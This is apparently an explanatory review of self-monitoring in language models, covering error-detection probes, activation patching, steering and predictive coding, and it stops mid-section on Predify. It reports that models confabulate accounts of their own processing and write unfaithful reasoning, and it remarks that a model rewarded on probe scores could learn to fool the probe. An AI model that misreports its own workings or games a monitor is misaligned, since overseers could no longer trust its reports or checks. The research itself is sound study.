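# Self-monitoring in AI systems: whether it corrects errors and whether its reports are true

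## Monitoring, control and report: three things to test separately

Self-monitoring in an AI system means that the system forms an internal signal about how its own processing is going. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it produces an answer, it may also compute a signal that tracks how likely the answer is to be wrong. Engineers want such signals because a system that catches its own mistakes needs less outside checking. Many models can also describe their own workings in words, and people often take those descriptions as information about the machine. Discussions tend to conflate the internal signals with the verbal descriptions, and to ask whether self-monitoring really corrects errors or only gives the system something to say about itself.

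*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that covers monitoring, control and report. The researchers put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, which gave a short answer with no reasoning and a confidence rating. They then showed it each question with its own answer and asked for a single letter, Y or N, for whether the answer was correct. Finally, they asked it for the correct answer. According to the dataset's answer key, 1,764 of the first answers were wrong. Gemma marked 540 of these as incorrect and the other 1,224 as correct. It later changed 528 of the 540 answers it had marked as incorrect, but it also changed 26.8% of the wrong answers it had marked as correct. In both groups, about a third of the new answers were right.

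Gemma's verdict was largely set before the researchers asked for it. They recorded the network's internal state at the line break directly after the answer, when the model had processed only the question and answer. A simple classifier could use that state to identify the wrong answers Gemma would later reject, and it did this much better than Gemma's stated confidence.

### Two levels and a third function

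The terms used here to separate monitoring from control come from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. The meta-level receives information from the object level through monitoring, and uses control to start an action there, let it continue or stop it. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

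A student preparing for an exam monitors how well they have learned each item and controls how long they study it. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall, and they later recalled 49%. They may have misjudged their learning, or judged it well and stopped anyway, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The same ambiguity arises with language models. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Eight withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 39 percentage points on average. Five kept nearly all their answers. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no error signal would behave the same way. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than nine in ten of its answers,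 although nearly all of them were right.

Nelson and Narens did not give report a separate place in their scheme because people's subjective reports were their main instrument for studying monitoring. They treated introspection as an imperfect instrument whose distortions needed to be charted. Researchers can read a neural network's internal state directly, so report can be treated as a third function, defined as a statement by the system about its own internal state or computation. Gemma's "N" is a minimal report that marks the answer as wrong without explaining how Gemma reached that verdict, but it is enough to fill in the combinations.

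| Combination | What Gemma did after a wrong first answer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Correction and report | Rejected the answer, then gave the right one | About a third of 528 |
| Report without correction | Rejected the answer, then kept it or gave another wrong one | 12, plus about two thirds of 528 |
| Correction without report | Endorsed the answer, then gave the right one anyway | About a third of 328 |
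| Neither | Endorsed the answer, then kept it or gave another wrong one | 896, plus about two thirds of 328 |

All four combinations occur in one model on one set of questions, so the two options in the popular question are not mutually exclusive. In the first row, Gemma's own Y or N was in the prompt when it gave its second answer, so the written verdict could have caused the change. Finding correction and report together does not show whether one internal signal caused both or whether the report caused the correction.

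Correcting an error and reporting it can also separate within longer reasoning. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, altered a number in a model's step-by-step solution and had the model continue. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake and recovered, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning a mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked instead for silent corrections of errors that models had made themselves, and found them only on questions that had probably leaked into the training data.

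### Reading and changing a network's internal state

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, using the numbers from earlier tokens as well. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, with 5,376 numbers per token at each layer.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. It usually multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers then test the probe on examples not used to train it.

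Researchers usually score a probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.96 at predicting which of Gemma's wrong answers the model would reject, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of the model's outward signals. Ordinary hedging is a far worse guide to error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge, and that hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56.

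AUROC measures how well scores rank cases, regardless of where the cut-off lies, so scores can have a high AUROC even when the resulting answers are no better than chance. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered YES all 1,200 times, though half the conclusions were invalid. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but the model's own output scores for YES and NO already reached 0.89, so most of what looked like hidden knowledge was present in the output scores. Those scores all fell on the YES side of the cut-off, and moving it raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without the probe.

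A test of monitoring also has to specify which kind of error a signal detects, because success on one kind does not carry over to the others. The error can be a bad step, a wrong final answer or, in systems that learn by forecasting, a prediction error, which is the gap between what the system predicted and what occurred. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes scored above 0.98 at detecting the corrupted step in every model, but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

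A network may not use a signal that can be read from it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the network. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the tokens of Gemma's answer with averages. Gemma's sensitivity, a measure of how well it tells right answers from wrong, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no discrimination. They then copied back the original activations at a single position and layer, a method called activation patching. Restoring the line break after the answer raised sensitivity to 0.89. Restoring the next token had no effect, even though a probe could read information about the verdict there too. Wiping out only the line break did not reduce sensitivity, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal.

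Steering adds a new vector to a model's activations instead of restoring the original ones. Researchers can compute this vector by averaging the activations over texts that have some property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. If adding the vector while the model runs shifts its behaviour towards that property, that direction has causal influence. Concept injection uses steering to test self-reports. Researchers add the vector for a known concept, then ask the model whether it notices anything.

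### First-order and second-order confidence

A system can find its own answer wrong only if it has evidence beyond what led it to choose that answer. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked this out for a task with two choices. A stimulus moves left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). The observer receives a noisy sample of evidence, $X_{act}$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and answers "right" if the sample is positive and "left" otherwise. Confidence, $z$, is the probability that the choice was correct.

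In a first-order account the same sample supplies both the choice and the confidence. With the two directions equally likely, Bayes' rule then gives

$$z = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

which never falls below 0.5. Evidence strong enough to favour the other answer would have produced the other answer. Suppose the stimulus moves left, $\sigma = 1$, and the sample happens to come out at +0.05. The observer answers "right" with a confidence of 0.52 and has no means of noticing the mistake. Now let a second, independent sample arrive at −1. The two together put the probability that "right" was correct at 0.13, and the observer can report an error or change its mind.

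Fleming and Daw's second-order model generalises this. The judging process has its own sample of the evidence, partly correlated with the sample that drove the choice. It uses its sample and the action taken to infer whether the action was right, much as we judge someone else's decision. Errors are easiest to detect when the second sample is precise. As the two samples become identical, errors can no longer be detected because both samples contain the same mistake.

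In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Gemma took the most probable token at every step, so by that measure its answer already looked best. The argument is somewhat weaker here than with two choices, because the leading answer to an open question may have a probability of only 0.2, which is itself a sign that it could be wrong. Token probabilities did separate Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76, but they cannot favour a different answer. Among the wrong answers, they predicted Gemma's Y or N about as well as chance, while its stated confidence predicted it with an AUROC of roughly 0.7. Kumaran and colleagues interpret that difference as evidence of a second-order signal and compare it to the difference between recognition and recall, since a person can fail to recall the right name and still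 recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

### What people notice and what they say

In people, too, error signals and awareness of errors don't always occur together. The error-related negativity, a dip in voltage recorded over the front and middle of the scalp, peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response (*Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*). *Error awareness and the insula* reviews studies which found that a smaller dip can go with a lower chance of noticing the error, whereas researchers had long assumed that the dip followed every error, noticed or not. Awareness depends on the dip only loosely, if at all, since Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) report awareness without it in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*.

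Noticing an error and correcting it also need to be measured separately. In *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* (Harsay, Spaan and colleagues, 2012), 14 volunteers had to look away from a target that appeared at one side of a screen, then press a button to indicate whether they had done so correctly. People typically fail to notice about half of their errors in this task. The researchers separately scored whether volunteers who glanced the wrong way then looked to the correct side, so an error could count as corrected even if the volunteer didn't notice it. Some adjustments do seem to depend on noticing the error. In earlier work that the paper cites, people slowed down after an error only when they were aware of it.

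Nelson and Narens were cautious about introspection partly because of 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who gathered evidence that people misreport the causes of their own choices. A confabulation is a plausible account of one's own processing that was not drawn from that processing, and language models produce clear examples. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. The training data is full of such statements by human writers about their drafts.

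Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective ("faithful" in this report's terms) if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. Their example is Gemini estimating its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from the style of its own output. But anyone reading the output could make the same guess. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

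Privileged access is missing there. A system has it when it has information about its own state that nobody could recover from its input or output alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an everyday example, since you can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself eat. Even privileged access may not be enough for introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) imagines a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow past some size. The message would be true and caused by the change it reports, yet the rule would do little more than check a threshold. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova similarly objects that many systems regulate themselves without anyone crediting them with introspection.

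None of this is required for correcting errors. Kumaran and colleagues also gave Gemma plausible wrong answers written by another model and labelled as a candidate's. Gemma accepted 31% of them, against 59% of its own wrong answers from the same set of questions. The comparison makes Gemma look better than it should, because Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly the first time and so could already produce the right answer. Still, the check worked on another model's answers, using only the question and the answer, which any other reader could see.

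## Reading from activations whether an answer will be right

A correctness probe learns to predict whether a model's final answer matches an answer key, unlike the classifier that picked out Gemma's rejected answers, which had learned to predict the model's own verdict. The probe takes little compute to run, because the network computes the activations anyway, and it could flag an error before the model has finished writing. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained correctness probes on a small language model, found that several early results were inflated, and published corrections and new tests.

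The model, Ouro, sends every token through the same 48 layers four times before predicting the next token. Kirin calls each pass a loop and reads activations from all four. The version in the main tests has 2.6 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a network), which Kirin kept fixed.

### Training and validating a probe

The work starts with questions whose answers a program can check. In Kirin's main task, the model is given a few facts and if-then rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question, with enough randomness that one question could get both right and wrong answers, and labeled each answer using a truth table.

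The next choice is what the probe should read. Kirin took the activations after three of the layers, on each of the four loops, and averaged them over the tokens. With 2,048 activations per layer, this gives a list $h$ of 3 × 4 × 2,048 = 24,576 numbers for each answer. The probe turns the list into an estimated probability that the answer is right,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A few thousand answers can't pin down 24,576 weights, and a probe with that much freedom can fit its training answers by accident. Kirin therefore compressed the activations first, keeping only the combinations that vary most (16 of them in the main test), and penalised large weights.

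The answers to any one question must then all go in the training set or all go in the test set. Otherwise, the probe can learn to recognise a question and repeat its label from training.

The last step is to compare the activations with simple predictors, because long answers, hesitant answers and answers to hard questions are wrong more often anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Kirin got an AUROC of 0.687 from text length alone and 0.731 from length plus token confidence. The activations alone gave 0.745, only slightly more, and adding them to the simple predictors gave 0.797. Combining them can also go wrong. In earlier versions, Kirin compressed the 24,576 activations and the handful of simple predictors together, which left the simple predictors with almost no weight.

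### How a probe can look better than it is

Some of Kirin's early results were misleading because related items had leaked between training and test. In Kirin (2026), *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, the task was to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. In the first version, Kirin made two examples from each pair, the difference between the replies' activations and the same difference with its sign flipped, and then split the examples at random. A linear probe that has fitted one of them automatically gets the other right. The probe scored 84.5% with the random split, but about 61% once Kirin split the data by pair. Another probe, which scored single replies, got 21.75%, far below chance, because a test reply often had its partner in training with the same conversation and the opposite label. Kirin first presented that result as a discovery about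 how the model stores preferences.

A scorer in the same paper read two replies together and picked the preferred one 95.2% of the time, but the test always showed the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the test with the preferred reply second, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Averaging the scores over both orders gave 64.7% accuracy.

A more common problem for correctness probes is that the text may already contain the answer. Kirin's early tests cut each answer just before the "FINAL ANSWER" line, and the result was described as a prediction made before the answer. An audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning. A probe that reads such text may be checking an answer rather than forecasting one. Text that stops just before the answer has a similar problem. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the model's final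 answer performed at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and reached 0.857 one token before it. The network has to prepare a word before writing it, so a high score at that point does not show when the model settled on its answer.

Labels can also be wrong. Kirin's GSM8K solutions originally had a limit of 224 tokens, and 60.6% of them counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions that gave an answer were correct. Many of the supposed errors were unfinished solutions, and a probe trained on those labels learns partly to predict which solutions will be long. Kirin also cut off the GSM8K text where the correct number first appeared, so the cut-off point depended on the label. The 0.797 above comes from this flawed set-up.

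A probe trained on sound labels may still not track correctness. Models tend to endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so the probe could be reading the model's opinion of an answer instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where the model's opinion is wrong. Lu took one right and one wrong answer per question from each of four models, asked the model whether it believed each answer, and fitted a direction in the activations to the correctness labels alone. Lu then tested directions fitted on mathematics questions on film questions, and vice versa. In both tests and for all four models, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Mistakes that the model endorses are the most important ones for a monitor to catch, but Lu selected these cases deliberately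 and does not estimate how common they are.

### What the first 48 tokens predict

To test whether the probe could predict errors before an answer stated its conclusion, Kirin generated about 600 new logic questions, read only the first 48 tokens of each answer, and dropped every answer in which a detector found a conclusion by then. Kirin chose 48 without looking at the labels, because it was the longest cutoff at which at least three quarters of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion. This left 412 answers to held-out questions, 45 of them wrong. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, while token confidence reached 0.515, which is little better than guessing.

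A probe can score well here by recognising hard questions. The number of steps in the proof and the length of the prompt, both fixed before the model starts writing, were enough to score 0.686 on these answers. Kirin ran that check after seeing the result, so a second test, on 1,164 harder questions, controlled for difficulty from the start. Its simple predictors included token confidence and six facts about the question. One of those facts was the correct option, which was included because the activations carry information about it. In the first set, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option an answer would give and applied it to 155 answers that turned out wrong. The probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model went on to give only 17.4% of the time.

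On the second set, the simple predictors reached 0.681 and the activations 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the simple predictors alone (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Whether the interval excludes zero depends on how the software splits the questions for cross-validation. Across questions, then, the activations add at most a little, although we can't tell from the similar scores how much of the probe's information is about difficulty.

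Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs from the held-out questions, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the simple predictors. The probe therefore picks up some information about the particular attempt, and most of it seems to relate to how early the answer states its conclusion. Over all 237 such pairs in the second set, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one in 78% of cases. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the rest. It used only the opening of each answer, usually well before either conclusion appeared, so something in the first tokens is associated with reaching a wrong conclusion early.

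Much of that can be seen in the text. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model for classifying text, on the same questions and the same 48 tokens. On the second set, DeBERTa scored 0.701 across questions and 0.719 within them, while the probe scored 0.683 and 0.740. Even a classifier that only counts words and letter sequences got 75% of the 73 pairs right. The text classifiers were less stable than the probe, though. On the first set, DeBERTa scored 0.770, but this fell to 0.523 when Kirin relabelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last. The probe stayed at 0.777.

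The signal within questions has so far appeared on only one task and in one version of the model. The probe picked the right solution in 53% of pairs on 2,000 GSM8K problems, and in 57% of pairs on the logic task with another version of Ouro. Both intervals include chance, but neither test rules out the signal, because these models made few mistakes or often failed to finish.

Other studies report higher scores but give less evidence that the scores reflect the quality of an attempt rather than the difficulty of the question. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 after 64 tokens, on 86 questions with three answers each. For most of those questions, the three answers were all right or all wrong, which leaves few chances to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues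 (2026) trained a probe that reached 0.95 on complete mathematics solutions by a model with 3 billion parameters. When they used it to choose among twelve solutions to the same problem, it chose a right one 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for a majority vote. We would expect such a small gain over random choice if much of the 0.95 came from telling hard problems from easy ones, although wrong solutions did score somewhat worse on average than right solutions to the same problem.

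*LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that models encode a notion of difficulty that differs from the human one, so human ratings of difficulty would not be a sufficient control. Its probes read the activations before the model had written anything and predicted success much better than question length or word counts did. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a probe at the same point predicted success on trivia but did worse on mathematics, where success depends more on what happens while the model works out its answer.

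Activations also have less of an advantage over a good text classifier. Word counters are weak classifiers. On Kirin's first set, one scored 0.641 and DeBERTa scored 0.770. This weakens Yuan and colleagues' argument that models conceal their errors, which relies on a probe scoring 0.79 on the first reasoning step and a word counter scoring only 0.59 on the same text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, gave a stronger classifier eleven features of the finished reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked. It scored 0.77 to 0.78, and their probe scored 0.81. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness over features of the prompt by about 3 percentage points or less. The paper's proposed explanation is that whether an answer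 is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, and a network need not represent it.

### What the loops add

Kirin used Ouro's repeated passes to measure when such information becomes readable, on a different task with more data, in which a probe ranks finished candidate answers by quality. A probe at layer 8 ranked one of the best candidates first 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance. The third-loop result was about as good as at the model's last layers. A probe trained on the fourth loop also worked on the first loop nearly as well as one trained there, so the information seems to lie along much the same direction throughout and is only weaker at the start.

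Looping is not necessary for any of this, since a probe on an ordinary language model could also rank candidates. The ranking probes' success also did not carry over to a different target. In a small test on 16 questions, Kirin used them to predict which of Ouro's own sampled answers were correct, and they scored at or below chance.

### What the signal was good for

Kirin tried to put the signal to use in several ways, mostly on the logic questions. The table gives the main comparisons.

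| What Kirin tried | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention: accept only the 70% of answers with the best scores | 92.6% of accepted answers right | 88.4% when ranking by length and token confidence |
| Reranking: pick one of four finished answers | Right on 27 of 32 questions | 24 using length and format; 20.7 expected at random |
| Early pruning: start six answers, keep two after 80 tokens, return one | 45.6% right | 42.2% when picking from four finished answers |
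| Steering with a trained adapter | 47.9% right | 45.8% with a random direction; 43.8% with none |
| Branching: perturb the activations partway and continue | Found a right answer in 61% of cases | 75% with ordinary sampling |
| Extra loops for questions that a probe marks as hard | Beat 95% of random allocations at none of 19 budgets | The same numbers of loops, allocated at random |

Probes were most clearly successful at deciding when to abstain. The probe in that test read the reasoning up to the final-answer line, so it was often assessing a conclusion the model had already written. That is not a drawback when the task is to decide whether to trust the conclusion. The 48-token probe was less useful here. Once Kirin had four finished answers to a question, along with their agreement, length and confidence, the early score added no measurable benefit, and its only advantage was being available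 sooner.

Reranking beat chance, but with only 32 questions, its lead over length and format could be luck. In an earlier test, the probe was right on 34 of 39 questions and the simple features on 35. Both scored well largely because most groups contained an answer that never finished, and avoiding that answer was enough to do well. The lead from early pruning is also within the margin of error.

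Kirin also built pruning into the loops, forking the computation into slightly perturbed branches and using a probe to choose which to continue. The probe kept the best branch in 96 of 99 decisions. But in 35 of the 48 tasks, every branch ended with the same result, so any choice would have kept a best branch.

None of seven ways of choosing the steering direction produced a consistent improvement. They included using the probe's own weights and using the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers. The adapter in the table, a small add-on network, had learned by trial and error to push the activations towards success. It received more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did about as well as a random push. Extra loops helped in general. Ouro solved 38% of 50 questions in at least one of two attempts with one loop, and 84% with two. But the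 probe was no use for deciding which questions should get extra loops. Kirin briefly fine-tuned the model so that adding a fixed direction would be associated with right answers. Adding the direction afterwards raised accuracy by 0.8 points, which is well within random variation, and the fine-tuning itself had lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

### Why a readable signal need not be a lever

A probe picks up whatever in the activations correlates with success, including features that don't cause it. For example, a hard question might leave a trace in the activations and also make a mistake likely. The probe can use the trace to predict the mistake, but erasing the trace wouldn't make the question easier.

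Yuan and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They took the direction $\hat{w}$ that their probe reads, scaled to length 1, and changed the activations as the model wrote:

$$h' = h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

With $\alpha=1$ this removes everything along the probe's direction. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model and by 1 point in a 7-billion-parameter model. Across all strengths, the changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 4. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, and compare it to a thermometer, which can show a fever but can't cure it.

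Yuan and colleagues got their most dramatic result by blending activations from a right solution into a wrong one in equal parts, which reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the added activations came from a different text and no longer matched the words around them. That mismatch could have caused the failure whatever role the error signal plays. Their retry experiment is more informative. When they asked the models to revise only the solutions that were wrong, accuracy rose by one point. Even a perfect detector would have helped very little there, because the models could not produce a better solution on request.

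A score for the whole answer also doesn't show where the reasoning failed. Subhnil and colleagues restarted wrong solutions from many points and checked whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some solutions, the model could still succeed up to a particular step but not after it. In the larger of two models, their probe rated 81% of these wrong solutions as more likely right than wrong. None of the individual probes they tested located the point of failure better than a rule based only on the solution's length.

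Kirin considered a geometric explanation, that the perturbations could not reach the directions that matter for success, and found no support for it. Kirin's best guess is that training never connected the directions one can push along with the outcomes a probe reads. If so, the connection would have to be trained in. Rewarding a model for its probe scores might do this, but the model could learn to fool the probe.

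These failures don't settle whether the signal can be used to improve answers. Most of Kirin's steering tests used between 6 and 12 tasks, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The changes to the activations were also tiny, averaging about 0.0003 per activation for the plain probe directions. Kirin applied them once, at the end of the prompt, without adjusting them by feedback as the answer developed, and took the directions from older probes rather than the 48-token one. Yuan and colleagues did not try training a model on the signal. Kirin also cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which steering along the typical path of the activations through a solution did improve results on long problems. Steering with directions taken straight from a correctness probe has therefore worked poorly in these small frozen models, but other directions may work better.

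### Gnosis: a larger reader of the same states

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) introduces Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters that estimates the probability that a language model's response is correct. Kirin's probes are linear and read averages, whereas Gnosis reads the last layer's activations for every token of the response, along with the attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. It compresses both into short summaries and computes the probability from them. The language model stays fixed. The training data were the same model's answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, labelled automatically against answer keys. For the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, generating the data and training Gnosis cost about $25 in total.

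With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions outside its training data. On mathematics and trivia, it clearly beat scores based on token probabilities, and it scored 7 to 18 points higher than a probe that read only the final answer token. It also matched or beat two much larger networks built to grade answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

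Gnosis avoids some of the errors that inflated Kirin's early results. Its trivia test has 18,000 questions with no overlap with the training set, and its mathematics tests come from separate competitions. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* excludes responses that never reach an answer instead of counting them as wrong. This keeps the labels clean, but the scores cover only responses that reach an answer, and one of the five models gave no answer to 36% of the mathematics problems.

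Difficulty is a bigger concern, because the mathematics test mixes problems from the AMC 12, an American school competition, with much harder ones from the AIME and HMMT. A system that only recognised hard problems would score well. The paper doesn't compare Gnosis with predictions based on answer length or question difficulty, and it doesn't test whether Gnosis can tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Gnosis was also trained on the model's own labelled answers, while the text readers it was compared with, the graders and Gemini, were not. A fine-tuned reader like Kirin's DeBERTa would have been a fairer comparison.

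Gnosis normally checks a complete response, including the answer. It did nearly as well after reading only 40% of a response, and its developers propose stopping bad attempts at that point to save computation. This use is valid even if the model has already stated an answer by then, but showing that Gnosis can forecast the outcome would require excluding responses that already contain an answer, as Kirin did.

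A version of Gnosis trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also judged mathematics answers by larger models of the same family, with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for versions trained on those larger models. Much of the information it uses therefore can't be specific to the model that wrote the answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found the same with probes given only the question. On standard tests, a probe on a model's own activations predicted that model's success no better than a probe on another model's activations did. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which would hide any private knowledge a model has about its own answers.

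## Using prediction errors as the error signal

Training a correctness probe requires answers labeled right or wrong, and the probe's score doesn't show how to change the activations to get a better answer. A predictive-coding network, by contrast, predicts its own input, so it can compute an error without labels, and that error also determines how the network should change. But the error measures how far the prediction is from the input, which may itself be wrong.

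### The error-correction loop

*Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) traces the method to video compression. Early schemes predicted that each frame would match the previous one and transmitted only the differences. In 1999 the neuroscientists Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a model of the visual cortex on a similar principle. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (Jiang and Rao, 2021) describes the model as a stack of levels, in which each level's state is an estimate of what causes the activity in the level below. Lower levels might represent edges, and higher levels whole objects.

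Each level predicts the activity of the level below, receives the difference between the prediction and the actual activity, and changes its own state to make the difference smaller. Let $x$ be the activity in the lower level, $r$ the state of the higher level and $W$ the weights that turn the state into a prediction. In the simplest case,

$$e = x - Wr, \qquad r \leftarrow r + \eta W^{\top} e$$

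where $e$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ is the step size. The transposed weights, $W^{\top}$, pass each error back to the parts of the state that contributed to the prediction. The rule is a form of gradient descent, which means that it moves $r$ in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.

If $r$ starts at zero, the first update is $\eta W^{\top}x$, which is much like what an ordinary network layer computes from its input. Jiang and Rao therefore regard a single pass through an ordinary image network as a first guess, which predictive coding then refines.

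Suppose every quantity is a single number, with $x = 10$, $W = 2$, $r = 3$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The first prediction is 6, so the error is 4. The update adds 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8 to $r$, which raises the prediction to 7.6 and reduces the error to 2.4. The next error is 1.44, and each later error is 60% of the one before.

Now suppose that the true value was 8, and that a faulty sensor reported 10.

| Updates | State $r$ | Prediction | Distance from the input (10) | Distance from the true value (8) |
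|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.28 | 8.56 | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4.57 | 9.14 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Many | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

After one update, the prediction is close to the truth. Each later update reduces the measured error but makes the prediction worse, until the measured error is zero and the prediction is as far from the truth as it was at the start. The network is in the same position as Fleming and Daw's first-order observer, who uses a single sample of evidence both to choose an answer and to judge it.

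### Precision and learned expectations

The full model has a second source of evidence, because the level above also predicts what $r$ should be. Call that prediction $m$. The update then weighs two errors against each other:

$$r \leftarrow r + \eta\left[\frac{W^{\top}e}{\sigma^2} + \frac{m-r}{\tau^2}\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the network's input, and $\tau^2$ is the assumed variance around the prediction from above. Each error is weighted by its precision, which is the inverse of its variance. Millidge and colleagues describe the resulting state as a compromise between the level below and the level above. They also note that PID control, a standard engineering method for keeping a quantity near a target, is a special case of predictive coding.

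In the example, suppose the network has learned that the value is usually 8, so $m = 4$, and that $\tau^2 = 1$. If it assumes that $\sigma^2 = 1$, the prediction settles at 9.6, still close to the faulty reading of 10. If it assumes a much noisier sensor, with $\sigma^2 = 16$, the prediction settles at 8.4, and the remaining error of 1.6 is a useful sign that the reading was unusual. But the same settings would also pull a correct reading of 10 down to 8.4. The correction only helps if the network estimates its input's reliability well.

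The weights hold learned expectations too. Suppose two sensors normally agree, and training has set $W$ so that a single number $r$ predicts both readings. If the sensors read 10 and 6, $r$ settles at 8, where the remaining errors of +2 and −2 cancel out in $W^{\top}e$. If the true value is 8, the estimate is right and the remaining errors reveal a problem with the input. But if both sensors wrongly read 10, $r$ settles at 10 and both errors are zero. Weights learned from good data can therefore expose corrupted input only when it breaks a pattern in that data.

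Jiang and Rao also describe a version of the model that ignores any error above a threshold. After training on pictures of two objects, one of them a duck, the network could recover the duck from an image in which other things partly covered it. It treated the large errors as faults in the input and did not use them to change its estimate. This works when the current estimate is roughly right, but if the estimate is badly wrong, the threshold could discard the evidence against it.

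### Predify: adding the loop to trained image networks

In *Predify* (2021), Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues added a predictive-coding loop to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two networks already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They divided each network into blocks of layers, five in VGG16 and eight in EfficientNetB0, and gave each block a feedback layer that predicts the activity of the block below. The lowest block's feedback layer predicts the image itself. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained the feedback layers to reconstruct the activity that clean images produce, which requires no labels.

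The network first processes an image in the usual way. The state $r_n$ of each block then changes at every time step:

$$r_n(t+1) = \beta F_n\big(r_{n-1}(t+1)\big) + \lambda m_n(t) + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,r_n(t) - \alpha\nabla E_{n-1}(t)$$

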